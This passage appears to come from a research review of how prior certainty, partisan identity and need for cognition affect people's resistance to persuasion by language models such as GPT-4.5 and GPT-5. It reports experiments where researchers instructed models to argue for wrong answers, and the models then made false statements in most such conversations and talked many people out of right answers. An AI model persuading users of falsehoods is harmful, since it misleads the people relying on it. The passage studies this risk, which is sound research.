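| Experiment | People taking advice | Adviser | Feedback on the right answer | Question in the fifth conversation |
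|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 students | GPT-4.5 | Yes | One they were unsure about |
| 2 | 128 students | GPT-4.5 | No | One they were unsure about |
| 3 | 420 students | GPT-4.5, in conversation or as a one-line hint | For half of them | The one they were most confidently right about |
| 4 | 263 US adults | GPT-5 or another participant | Yes | One they were very sure about, rightly or wrongly |

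Every extra 10 points of initial confidence lowered the odds of persuasion by about 11% in the first experiment and by 21% to 24% in the other three. In the second experiment, participants began the fifth conversation 23% confident on average, and the model persuaded them 89% of the time. In the third, they began it 95% confident in the right answer, but without feedback the model still persuaded 44% of them to accept the wrong one. Feedback strongly affected whether people learned to distrust a bad adviser, which matters for the choice of defences.

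Some of this difference would arise without any persuasion. A person who is barely sure may choose the other answer simply because someone asks again, and none of the experiments had a group that reconsidered without advice. Jones and colleagues estimate the chance of such a switch as

P(switch by chance) = (1 − c) / 2

where c is the person's initial confidence, from 0 to 1. This gives 25% for someone who is 50% confident and 5% for someone who is 90% confident. The formula is an assumption, but it shows that confident people would probably switch less often even if the adviser had no effect on anyone. A fairer test compares people who are equally confident and asks whether those who are right resist more than those who are wrong.

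### Certainty as a partial guard of true beliefs

For that comparison, Jones and colleagues pooled 677 conversations in which a language model disagreed with the participant. They used only first conversations, before the adviser had any record, and those fifth conversations in which it was equally likely to be right or wrong whatever its record. The models succeeded 81% of the time when they argued for the right answer and 71% of the time when they argued for the wrong one. The gap depended on how sure people had been. These are the success rates that the researchers' statistical model predicts:

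| Participant's first answer | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|
| Right, so the model argues for a falsehood | 82% | 60% |
| Wrong, so the model argues for the truth | 83% | 77% |

People who were only moderately sure of their answer followed the adviser toward the truth about as often as away from it. People who were 90% confident followed it toward the truth 17 percentage points more often than away from it. Nearly all of this gap came from people who had started with the right answer, since those who had started with the wrong one were almost as easy to persuade when they were sure as when they weren't.

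The small decline among people who began wrong, from 83% to 77%, was not statistically significant (p = 0.105). The 95% confidence interval for the slope includes both a fall in success to about 67% at high confidence and a slight rise. The evidence that the two groups differed is stronger (p = 0.003). The participants' confidence ratings also suggest this, with the truth's advantage growing from about 5 points to about 14.

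Confident people who are right probably often know why they are right, and can check what the adviser tells them against that knowledge. Confident people who are wrong face an argument that holds up when they question it. The third experiment supports this explanation. Among participants who received no feedback, the model won 81% of its early disagreements when it argued for the truth and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. One-line hints, which named an answer without giving reasons, succeeded 25% of the time for right answers and 32% for wrong ones. The truth therefore had an advantage only when people could hear the case for it and question it, which suggests that right answers didn't simply look more plausible once pointed out. Models also made false statements in 94% of conversations when defending a wrong answer, compared with 7% when defending a right one, so well-informed participants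 had plenty of errors to catch. However, people's own ratings of their expertise did not predict resistance, which is awkward for this explanation.

Prior certainty gives only partial protection, for two reasons. First, a model could still talk most people out of a right answer that they held with 90% confidence. Second, people are often certain of things that are false. In these experiments, 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Out of 100 such answers, about 55 would be right, and a misleading adviser who argued against all 55 could expect to overturn about 33. The researchers had looked for questions that people often get wrong, so everyday certainty is probably more accurate.

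This protection may also weaken as persuaders improve. In the final conversations of the fourth experiment, human advisers succeeded 65% of the time when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood, a gap of 32 points. GPT-5's rates were 78% and 63%, a gap of 15 points. The difference between these gaps could be due to chance (p = 0.27), but it would be expected if a skilled persuader can make a decent case for almost anything. GPT-5 also never abandoned its assigned answer in 702 conversations, whereas GPT-4.5 sometimes did.

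All of the pooled results come from an exploratory analysis. The test that Jones and colleagues had planned for the first experiment found no advantage for the truth, with 76% success for true answers and 82% for false ones. That fits the later pattern, because people were unsure about the questions in those conversations, but the researchers found the pattern after seeing the data.

### Whether easy questions explain the result

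Perhaps certainty does not itself cause resistance, and easy questions produce both. One of the 30 questions concerns a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10, so the jar is half full on day 9. People who see this will be very sure of it, and an adviser who has to argue for day 5 has few plausible arguments. GPT-4.5 gave up on the false answer in 54% of those conversations. If enough of the questions were like this, confidence and resistance would go together even if certainty had no effect of its own.

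The statistical model partly addresses the problem by giving each question its own baseline, which allows for questions on which everyone is hard to persuade. But it uses the same baseline whichever answer the adviser defends, so it can't represent the imbalance in the sourdough question, where one answer is much easier to defend than the other. The imbalance varied widely between questions. For a few, the true answer was harder to defend, as when the adviser had to argue that 0.999 recurring equals 1.

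A more direct check is to remove the conversations in which the model conceded, only 12 of the 677, because these were the most hopeless cases. Without them, the truth's overall advantage shrank and narrowly missed statistical significance, but its dependence on confidence became slightly stronger. Jones and colleagues warn that this comparison isn't neutral either, because a participant's persistent and well-informed questions may have made the model concede. Confident answers were also wrong nearly half the time, which is evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that people felt sure mainly because the questions were easy.

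Easy questions may well be part of the explanation, but they are therefore unlikely to be all of it. To settle the matter, researchers would have to change people's certainty without changing the question. They could tell some participants before the conversation that most people had given the same answer, much as in the experiment on university policy. If the added certainty made people keep right answers more than wrong ones, then certainty itself would protect them. If it made them keep both equally, the protection would come from the knowledge that often accompanies certainty. The second outcome seems more likely, since hearing that others agree doesn't help people spot a bad argument.

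### Strong and weak opinions in political debates

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) used debates that come closer to ordinary political argument than quiz questions about melting ice do. They recruited 900 people in the United States for ten-minute online debates on propositions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Each participant defended a randomly assigned side against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

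In a study by Salvi and colleagues, people who debated GPT-4 had 81% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent than people who debated a human, when GPT-4 had personal details about them and the human did not. The researchers divided their 30 topics into three sets by how strong opinions on them tended to be. GPT-4's advantage was clear on topics where opinions were weak or moderate. On topics where opinions were strong, it was 64% and not statistically significant (p = 0.14).

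The result is weak evidence that people with firm opinions resist persuasion by language models. The confidence interval for the high-strength topics runs from −15% to +216%, which includes the overall figure of 81%. The result also compares GPT-4 with human opponents, and the difference between them would shrink if people with strong opinions resisted both equally well, or if both were very persuasive.

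The measure of strength is also a problem. It was the average distance from neutral of 60 other people's opinions, so it measured how extreme opinion on a topic was. A participant who had never thought about a divisive topic would still count as debating a high-strength one. Nobody asked the debaters how certain they were. Jones and colleagues did ask their participants, so their experiments are much better evidence about certainty, although they too doubt that their results carry over to politics and ethics, where beliefs are often tied to identity.

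### The same person on different questions

In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants were 91% confident on average about the questions in their first four conversations and 21% confident about the question in their last. The researchers picked the questions to produce this contrast, which was possible only because people's certainty varied so much between questions.

Certainty is somewhat related to individual traits, including age. Visser and Krosnick, in *Development of Attitude Strength Over the Life Cycle*, report that people are more certain of their attitudes and less susceptible to attitude change in middle adulthood than in early or late adulthood. The students in Jones and colleagues' first three experiments were about 21 on average, so they may have been easier to persuade than people in their forties or fifties would be.

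A conversation can also create certainty. After the last discussion in the first experiment, participants' confidence on the question they had been so unsure about rose from 21% to 76%, while the share with the right answer fell from 51% to 47%. If researchers had measured certainty that afternoon, they would have found firm views, many of which a chatbot had just supplied.

An electrician who rejects a chatbot's bad advice about wiring may still accept its bad advice about pensions. People tend to consult chatbots about things they are unsure of, so prior certainty gives them little protection on those questions.

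## Identity strength and partisanship

Changing your mind about politics can mean disagreeing with your own side, so many psychologists expect people with a strong group identity to resist persuasion. A separate claim is that everyone, even people with weak loyalties, will resist more when the persuader seems to belong to the other side. Experiments with language models give some support to both claims, but the evidence for the second is stronger.

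### How researchers measure identity strength

One approach is to ask how important a belief is to someone's view of the world. Importance is distinct from certainty and need not involve a group. Someone may base much of their understanding of politics on the Kennedy assassination without knowing anyone who agrees with them.

Political scientists more often measure how strongly people are attached to a party. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, placed Americans on a six-point scale from strong Democrat to strong Republican and counted those at the two ends as strong partisans. A person's score is the same for every topic, although a strong Republican may have no particular feelings about trade deficits.

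They also measured affective polarisation, which is dislike and distrust of the opposing party. Participants rated their agreement with three statements: that their party identity was connected to their core moral beliefs, that they would want to stop seeing a friend who turned out to support the other party, and that the other party's supporters act in ways their own side could never understand. Only the first statement is about the participant's own identity. People can detest one party without feeling much loyalty to the other, so a high score doesn't always mean a strong identity.

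### Why identity might block persuasion

In 2006 the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge reported experiments in which students judged arguments about gun control and affirmative action. The students rated arguments for their own side as stronger. They also spent longer on the opposing arguments, much of that time thinking of objections. Taber and Lodge called this motivated scepticism. In McGuire's terms, these students took in the message but did not yield to it.

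The legal scholar Dan Kahan suggested that people might judge evidence in whatever way keeps them in good standing with their group. One voter's opinion about climate change has no noticeable effect on the climate, but it can lose that voter the respect of friends who think otherwise. Such identity-protective reasoning would lead people who identify strongly with a group to reject even good arguments when accepting them would damage their standing in it.

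Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes the idea more exact:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Someone who reasons protectively lets group loyalty alter their estimate of this ratio, for example by treating a sound study as worthless because of its conclusion.

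### The objection from different starting beliefs

People can respond differently to the same evidence without any such motive, because they began with different beliefs. Suppose a chatbot presents evidence that would be three times as likely if a conspiracy theory were false as if it were true (a likelihood ratio of 1/3). For someone who is 60% sure of the theory, the odds fall from 1.5 to 0.5, or 33%. For someone who is 95% sure, they fall from 19 to about 6.3, or 86%. The first person drops 27 percentage points and the second only 9, although both gave the evidence the same weight. If strong partisans tend to start near 95%, they will look resistant for this reason alone.

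Starting beliefs also affect whom people should trust. If your bathroom scale shows that you have lost 20 kilograms since yesterday, you should conclude that the scale is broken. Someone with good reason to hold a belief can likewise take a contrary argument as a sign that its source is unreliable. For this reason, Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argued in 2020 that the usual experiments on motivated reasoning cannot separate a political motive from the beliefs that tend to go with it.

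Researchers can partly answer the objection by randomly varying the political meaning of an issue, because people in the different conditions will then have similar starting beliefs on average. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) describes a 2016 experiment of this kind by Mullinix, in which people judged proposals on tax cuts or education. Party endorsements, political polarisation and the personal importance of the issue all influenced their support for the proposals and how strong they found the arguments. But a voter who shares a party's values can sensibly treat its endorsement of an obscure bill as evidence that the bill is good.

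The motive for resistance may not matter when predicting who will resist, but it does when deciding how to respond. Better evidence should eventually persuade someone with a strong starting belief, but it may do little for someone protecting their place in a group.

### Conspiracy believers who changed their minds

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) used DebunkBot, the chatbot whose transcripts Wardle and colleagues later read, to test whether evidence can change belief in conspiracy theories. This looked like a hard case because, according to one popular account, conspiracy theories satisfy psychological needs and bind believers to a group, so facts should make almost no difference.

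Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo condensed the description into a short statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers excluded anyone who rated it below the midpoint and randomly assigned the rest to three rounds of conversation with the model about either the theory or an unrelated topic. For conversations about the theory, they gave the model the participant's reasons and rating and instructed it to persuade the participant that the theory was wrong. Participants knew they were talking to an AI. The conversations took 8.4 minutes on average.

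In the 2024 article, debunking lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the control conversation in the first study and by 12.3 points more in the second. In the first study, 27.4% of the treated participants ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. Participants in the first study had rated a list of 15 well-known conspiracy theories beforehand. The second study left out this list in case it had suggested ideas to them. It also blocked pasting, so that participants couldn't easily have another chatbot write their answers.

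The researchers contacted participants from the first study again after ten days and two months. Belief had not risen significantly at either point. About 14% did not complete the follow-up, but even if all of them had returned to their original belief, the effect would have been 12.7 points.

In June 2026 the journal *Science* published an expression of concern about the article. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that an error in merging code had added extra rows to the public dataset. The corrected data that Costello and colleagues released in September 2026 contain 748 screened participants from the first study and 1,346 from the second. Of these, 2,044 rated their belief both before and after the conversation, whereas the original article had counted 2,190 believers.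 The main results held after the correction. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still present two months later. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan also told the website Retraction Watch, for *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the results in two of their own experiments.

### When the belief matters to the believer

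Before the conversation, participants rated how important the theory was to their personal beliefs or their understanding of the world. In the 2024 analysis, debunking had less effect on participants who gave higher ratings (p = 0.025). Among those who gave the highest rating, it lowered belief by 5.8 points, less than half the average effect in either study. This is the best evidence from conversations with a language model that identity strength, in the sense of personal importance, predicts resistance.

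The evidence that people resist persuasion more when their theory is important to them is still fairly thin. Allowing the effect to vary with importance explained only 0.3% more of the variation in how far people moved. The 95% confidence interval for the most committed group ran from 0.3 to 11.4 points, so the data were consistent with anything from almost no effect to one close to the average. A post hoc machine-learning analysis gave a median of 9.7 points for people who called their theory "extremely important".

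All of these estimates come from the sample before the correction. The summary of the correction states that people with deeply entrenched beliefs still changed their minds, but it does not give corrected results by importance. Removing about 4% of participants is unlikely to reverse the general pattern, but it could easily change whether an interval that began at 0.3 includes zero. The safer conclusion is that people who cared most about their theory changed their beliefs less than others did, though they probably still changed them somewhat.

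Political identity mattered less than the importance of the belief. Neither political orientation nor political extremism consistently changed the size of the effect, although trust in AI and in institutions did. The type of theory made no significant difference. Debunking lowered belief in fraud in the 2020 US presidential election by 10.6 points and belief in conspiracy theories about COVID-19 by 11.8 points. Belief fell by 9.1 points even among people in the top tenth for general conspiracy belief, who endorsed nearly all of the 15 well-known theories.

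These figures may overstate how persuadable committed believers are, because people who have organised their friendships around a conspiracy theory may be less willing to discuss it with a chatbot.

### Prejudice and election fraud

Antisemitic conspiracy theories are linked to religious, ethnic and ideological identities, and often to prejudice. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues recruited 1,224 Americans who endorsed at least one such theory, such as the claim that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. One group had a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet meant to talk them out of their belief, a second discussed working from home with the model, and a third only read that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory.

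Debunking reduced belief by 13.1 points compared with the conversation about working from home, and by 9.3 points compared with a statement that only labelled the belief as dangerous. The effect did not differ significantly by party, or between people who made openly antisemitic remarks to the chatbot and people who didn't. It was weaker among the quarter of participants who believed most strongly in antisemitic theories overall, and among those who viewed Jews least favourably.

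About a month later, 896 participants returned. Average belief in the debunking group was 82.3 before the conversation, 67.4 right after it, and 70.3 at the follow-up. Belief in the control group had also fallen, so Rabb and colleagues estimate that about half of the original effect remained.

This is good evidence that argument can weaken a belief even when it is closely tied to identity in society. It is weaker evidence about people who identify strongly with a group, because none of the reported tests measured how closely participants tied the belief to their own religion or ethnic group. The closest measure was prejudice, and more prejudiced people resisted somewhat more.

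The table compares these results, with the figures from Costello and colleagues as they stood before the correction.

| Belief or group | Fall in belief compared with control (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any conspiracy theory, first study | 16.8 | 13.8 to 19.7 |
| Any conspiracy theory, second study | 12.3 | 10.1 to 14.7 |
| Fraud in the 2020 US election | 10.6 | 5.5 to 15.7 |
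| COVID-19 conspiracy theories | 11.8 | 7.0 to 16.6 |
| Antisemitic conspiracy theories | 13.1 | 10.5 to 15.7 |
| People who rated their theory most important | 5.8 | 0.3 to 11.4 |

A smaller study seems to contradict them. In *Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud Using ChatGPT*, a master's thesis at the University of Maryland, Conway (2025) reports that the median change in belief after a three-round conversation was zero. Conway suggests that brief factual rebuttals rarely dislodge beliefs that rest on certainty, moral conviction or partisan identity.

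Only 25 people took part, though, with 15 discussing election fraud and 10 discussing the best genre of music. If ratings on a 100-point scale have an unexplained standard deviation of 15, roughly what the effects in the DebunkBot studies imply, a comparison of groups this small can reliably detect only a difference of about 17 points, which is larger than any effect in the table. The median change in the music group was also zero, so something other than partisan identity may explain why people didn't change their ratings. The conversations were also uneven because the model drifted from its instructions and made unsupported claims.

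In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) report a much larger test of the same belief, with two experiments on 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Conversations with a model reduced confidence in those claims more than a control conversation or a simple statement that the claims were wrong did. Tailoring the arguments to participants' values worked no better than tailoring the information to their claims, which is surprising if people resist because they feel their identity is threatened. Confidence fell most among the strongest deniers. They also had the most room to drop, so this doesn't show that strong denial makes people persuadable, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that strong deniers can't be persuaded.

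### Arguments against a person's own party

Elections test loyalty more directly. Before the 2024 presidential election in the United States and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, randomly assigned people to talk with a model that promoted one of the two leading candidates. Participants knew that the model would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

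People in all three countries moved toward the candidate they liked less, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. The American experiment had more than 2,000 participants. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points toward Kamala Harris after about six minutes with a model that favoured her. Partisans did not become more opposed to the other side's candidate when a model openly argued for that candidate.

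Likely Trump voters didn't move far toward Harris, however. In the British experiments on political issues, people who initially disagreed with the model moved 15.2 points. Loyalty to a candidate could explain much of this gap, because supporting Harris would have meant breaking with their party, while changing one's mind about a planning law does not. But likely Trump voters had already heard a great deal about both candidates, so a chatbot had less new information to give them. The two sets of experiments also differed in their models, countries and questions. Researchers could separate loyalty from familiarity by testing equally well-known issues on which the parties don't disagree.

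Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, compared people whose party the model argued against with people whose party it supported. The 1,523 American participants chose whether to support or oppose proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. They discussed some of the proposals with a model for three minutes before choosing. Some models had instructions to argue for the liberal or the conservative side, while others just discussed the topic. Participants were not told which side the model was on, so any partisan effect had to come from the arguments.

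Aldahoul and colleagues found that arguing against a participant's party cut the model's odds of persuasion roughly in half (odds ratio 0.51, 95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.83), which corresponds to a drop of about 6 percentage points. Of six planned moderators, only this one remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and only when they pooled all the conversations. The result contradicted both their pilot study and their prediction that people would move about equally whether the model argued for or against their party's side. They treat it as a finding to replicate before anyone relies on it.

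Two further details call for caution. The outcome was a choice between support and opposition, so people who started out firmly opposed could seem resistant even if their opinions shifted as much as anyone's. This may be why the result differs from those of experiments with 100-point scales. The gap was also almost as large for models that weren't told to take a side (odds ratio 0.55), although those models didn't persuade people on average. Perhaps they moved supporters one way and opponents the other. It seems at least as likely that some of the gap reflects people's opinions before the conversation, since the researchers adjusted for party and ideology but didn't ask for an initial opinion on each proposal.

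Even if the result is right, it compares sides rather than strength of party attachment. Weak and strong Democrats who hear a conservative argument both count as facing the other party's case.

### When the model seems to belong to the other side

DiGiuseppe and Robison tested the effect of the source by changing only what participants believed about it. Between December 2025 and January 2026, they recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Every participant had a three-round conversation with GPT-4.1, which the researchers had instructed to persuade them of the economists' view without making anything up.

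Before the conversation, a random half of the participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the opposing party. Half of this group also read about Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Republicans read that he had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had donated to Democrats, while Democrats read that he had donated a million dollars to Trump's inaugural fund. Both also saw a photograph of Altman with a politician from the opposing party. Of the remaining participants, half read a general warning that AI systems can be biased, and half read nothing.

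Among people who read no warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.86 points after the stronger partisan warning, which is 28% less (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%), and by 0.93 after the milder one. With the stronger warning, 22.1% of people completely abandoned their belief, compared with 34.4% of those who read no warning. The general warning made practically no difference, so people seem to have reacted to the idea that the model was against their side, not merely that it might be wrong.

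The true reduction may be larger than 28%. The researchers chose participants who agreed with a mistaken belief, so some of the fall in agreement was probably regression to the mean, and the study had no group without a persuasive conversation to measure it. If ratings would have fallen by 0.2 points anyway, the model's own effect went from 1.00 to 0.66, a reduction of 34%.

The people who read the stronger warning wrote more and argued more with the model, but they didn't become noticeably more dismissive. This fits motivated scepticism, in which people put effort into resisting, better than it fits the idea that they stopped listening. Different starting beliefs could also explain the result here, because someone who learns that an adviser is biased has good reason to ask harder questions.

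The warning reduced persuasion whether or not the mistaken belief matched the participant's party line, which favours a group-based explanation. A Republican who supports rent control might reasonably find a supposedly left-wing chatbot's argument against it more credible than usual, because the argument goes against the chatbot's supposed leanings. Yet the warning seems to have weakened persuasion in such cases too. The participant may have been reacting to whose side the chatbot was on, or may just have concluded that it was unreliable about everything.

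Not every sign that a model is an outsider makes it less persuasive. In the debates in *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), participants said they trusted a model less when they believed it was Chinese, but it persuaded them just as well, and they didn't argue with it more or become more hostile. On topics closer to their identity, participants conceded more slowly in writing even as their opinions changed, so a guarded transcript doesn't prove that someone resisted persuasion. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* that debunking still worked when participants thought the model was a human. This may be because a foreign or artificial source doesn't seem to have a stake in an argument about taxes, whereas the partisan warnings told people directly that the model was biased against them.

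DiGiuseppe and Robison also checked whether the warnings worked better on strong partisans, or on people who scored high on affective polarisation, and found no significant difference. This tests whether a warning added more resistance in strong partisans than in others, not whether strong partisans moved less overall. The test was also not very sensitive. The stronger warning's average effect was 0.22 standard deviations, with a standard error of about 0.06. If half of the participants were strong partisans, the difference between the two halves would have a standard error of about 0.11, and the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.31 or more. It could therefore have missed a warning that was twice as effective on strong partisans as on weak ones.

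Still, the warnings clearly affected partisans, and the effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. Most people in the group that read nothing had no strong view of ChatGPT's politics. That may change, since Donald Trump has called AI "woke" and prominent Democrats have questioned whether language models are neutral. If one party's supporters come to see chatbots as aligned with the other party, they could become harder to persuade without any change in their traits. The model in this experiment was correcting mistakes, so the added resistance left some people with false beliefs.

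## Need for cognition

People with a high need for cognition seek out and enjoy hard thinking on most subjects, so the trait could affect every conversation they have with a chatbot. According to the main theory of the trait, they should be easier to persuade with strong arguments and harder with weak ones. Two recent studies with language models seem to conflict on the overall effect. In one, people who enjoyed thinking changed their answers less, and in the other they reported changing their opinions more.

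### How researchers measure it

John Cacioppo and Richard Petty published a 34-statement scale of need for cognition in 1982. Cacioppo, Petty and Kao shortened it to 18 statements in *The efficient assessment of need for cognition* (1984), and some researchers now use only six. People rate how well each statement describes them, from 1 to 5 in one six-statement version. Some of its statements are about preferring complex problems to simple ones, liking responsibility for things that take a lot of reasoning, and enjoying tasks that call for new solutions. Others, such as one about not finding thinking fun, are worded the opposite way, so researchers reverse their scores and a 1 counts as a 5.

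The need for cognition scale measures how much people enjoy thinking, not how well they do it. Someone can love chess problems and rarely solve one. Scores correlate moderately with tests of verbal reasoning, so a researcher who finds that high scorers resist persuasion should check whether ability explains it. Thinking more can also lead to errors. After studying a list of related words, high scorers are more likely than low scorers to falsely remember a related word that wasn't on it, because they thought more about the connections between the words.

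### The elaboration likelihood model

Petty and Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model is a theory of when people think about a message and what happens when they do. Elaboration means examining the arguments and relating them to what one already knows. How much a person elaborates depends on motivation and ability. Motivation comes partly from the situation, for instance when a proposal would affect the person directly, and partly from lasting traits such as need for cognition. Ability depends on having enough time and background knowledge and few distractions. For example, someone who doesn't know how interest rates work lacks the ability to judge an argument about them, even if they badly want to.

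People with plenty of motivation and ability to think about a message take what Petty and Cacioppo call the central route to persuasion. They weigh each argument, and the balance of their thoughts for and against it determines how far they change their minds. More thought makes a strong argument more persuasive, because it prompts mostly favourable thoughts, and a weak argument less persuasive, because it prompts objections. People who lack motivation or ability take the peripheral route and rely on cues that need little thought, such as how expert the speaker seems or how many arguments there are. Most people fall somewhere between these extremes.

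The theory therefore predicts that need for cognition will change the effect of argument quality. The table uses invented numbers to show how many points people might move toward a message.

| Need for cognition | Strong arguments | Weak arguments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| High | 9 | 1 | 5 |

On average, people with a high need for cognition are no more resistant to persuasion than people with a low one, but argument quality makes a difference of 8 points for them and only 2 for low scorers. An experiment would therefore make the trait look protective if it used only weak arguments, and like a weakness if it used only strong ones. In McGuire's model, a trait that helps people find flaws in an argument makes them less likely to yield. The elaboration likelihood model adds that this depends on whether the argument has flaws to find.

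Researchers testing this theory usually choose their arguments by asking other people to write down their thoughts about each one, and they count an argument as strong if most of those thoughts are favourable. A false argument can therefore count as strong if readers can't see what is wrong with it.

### The classic experiments

In 1983, Cacioppo, Petty and Morris gave students with high or low need for cognition either strong or weak arguments for a comprehensive exam that undergraduates would have to pass. In research using this topic, a typical strong argument was that such exams had raised test scores at other universities, and a typical weak one was that undergraduates should take exams because graduate students had to. According to Macmillan's *Need for Cognition*, a textbook summary, students with high need for cognition favoured the exam more when the arguments were strong, while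 argument strength made less difference to those with low need for cognition.

Stubbornness does not easily explain this pattern, because stubborn people would have resisted the strong arguments too. The pattern is close to discernment, although the researchers varied how convincing the arguments were and not whether they were true. But a student could see through the weak arguments without special knowledge, and current language models rarely argue that badly.

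Cacioppo, Petty and colleagues (1986), in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Persuasion*, found that people with a high need for cognition were more likely to think about a message and elaborate on it. But according to an encyclopedia article, *Need for Cognition*, low scorers can think as much and as well as high scorers when a situation strongly calls for it, and high scorers may not make the effort when it doesn't. A conversation that requires a considered reply every few seconds might therefore reduce the trait's effect.

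In 1992 Curtis Haugtvedt and Petty tested whether need for cognition affects how well new attitudes last and withstand opposing messages. In their first experiment, people watched an advertisement for an answering machine. High and low scorers liked the product about equally straight afterwards, but the high scorers' opinions held up better over the next two days. In the second experiment, people read that a food additive was unsafe, which persuaded both groups to a similar extent, but high scorers held on to their new belief better after reading an opposing message. The field experiment in *Persuasive Communication of Risk Information* also linked need for cognition to how long attitudes lasted, which suggests that the first result isn't confined to the laboratory.

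In these experiments, high scorers resisted the second message because they had thought about the first one and accepted it. The trait may therefore not always protect people. If a chatbot gives a thoughtful person a convincing but false argument, a later correction may have less effect on them than on someone who barely paid attention. Resisting the correction could also strengthen the false belief, since resisting a message makes people more certain mainly when they have thought hard about it.

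### Students who argued with an adviser

The best recent evidence that need for cognition reduces persuasion by language models comes from experiments by Jones and colleagues, in which an adviser argued for a right or wrong answer to a tricky factual question. In the first three experiments, students completed a questionnaire about susceptibility to persuasion, and one of its ten subscales measured need for cognition. For each additional standard deviation of need for cognition, the adviser was 3.9 percentage points less likely to succeed, and the student's confidence moved 3.6 points less toward the adviser's answer.

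After correcting for the ten subscales tested, the result for confidence was still significant (p = .009), but the result for switched answers narrowly missed significance (p = .054). No other subscale had a significant result after the correction. Both measures come from the same conversations and show effects in the same direction, so the difference in significance isn't evidence that the trait affects confidence without affecting choices.

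The effect is modest and imprecisely estimated. Before correction, the p-value for switched answers was .005, which implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.2 to 6.6 points. At the central estimate, a student one standard deviation above average in need for cognition would be about 8 points less likely to give in than a student one standard deviation below. Prior certainty made a larger difference, at least among people whose first answer was right.

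The students answered the questionnaire after their conversations, so being persuaded could have affected their scores. Someone who has just followed bad advice several times, and seen the corrections, may feel less keen on hard thinking. But many of the students had not yet seen the right answers when they answered the questionnaire. If the link between scores and persuasion were equally strong among them, this explanation would be less likely.

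The analysis also leaves open whether need for cognition improved discernment. Jones and colleagues adjusted for whether the adviser was defending the truth but report only one overall effect of the trait. A reduction of about 4 points could mean that high scorers were 4 points harder to persuade of anything. If the adviser argued for truths and falsehoods equally often, it could also mean that they were 8 points harder to persuade of falsehoods and no harder to persuade of truths. The elaboration likelihood model predicts something closer to the second pattern. The data are public, so other researchers could check.

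### Four weeks of conversations in Italy

*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) seems to point the other way. In spring 2025, 770 Italian adults each had four weekly conversations with a language model. The researchers randomly assigned each person to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, DeepSeek-chat V3 or a Mistral model. Each person discussed climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation, and kept the same model and topic throughout.

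Participants first wrote at least 50 words about their view. The software added a hidden request for the model to point out any fallacies in their arguments. It later added instructions to keep replies to about 100 words and not let the participant change the subject. The website also encouraged participants to challenge the model, for example by asking whether it was sure. After ten turns, participants rated how much the conversation had changed their opinion and how convinced they still were of their original arguments. They also said how much of an imaginary €100 they would keep instead of donating to a relevant charity.

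Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, found that people with a higher need for cognition reported more opinion change, as did people who trusted language models more and people who were more agreeable or extraverted. In one of their two main analyses, all the measured predictors together, including the topic, the model and the emotional tone of the conversations, explained about 17% of the variation in reported change, so need for cognition can account for only part of that.

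The article's title is too strong, because the study had no control group and can't show who would have changed their mind without the conversations. Some people who enjoy thinking may have read about climate change between sessions because the study got them interested. The experiments by Jones and colleagues had no such control group either.

### Why the two results differ

The most likely explanation is that the studies measured different things. Jones and colleagues asked the same question twice and counted movement toward the answer the adviser was defending. Talk2AI asked people how much they thought their opinion had changed, and Graham and Coppock found that people often answer such questions by restating their attitude. Talk2AI also didn't ask in which direction they had moved. Its models had no assigned side, so participants had no fixed position to resist. A participant might also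 report a large change after giving up one bad argument for a view they still held.

Carrillo and colleagues interpret the rating as a person's sense of having been influenced, which may not reflect a lasting change of belief. Their other results support this interpretation, since participants who began highly convinced of their arguments rarely became much less convinced over the four weeks, even though participants commonly reported changing their opinions.

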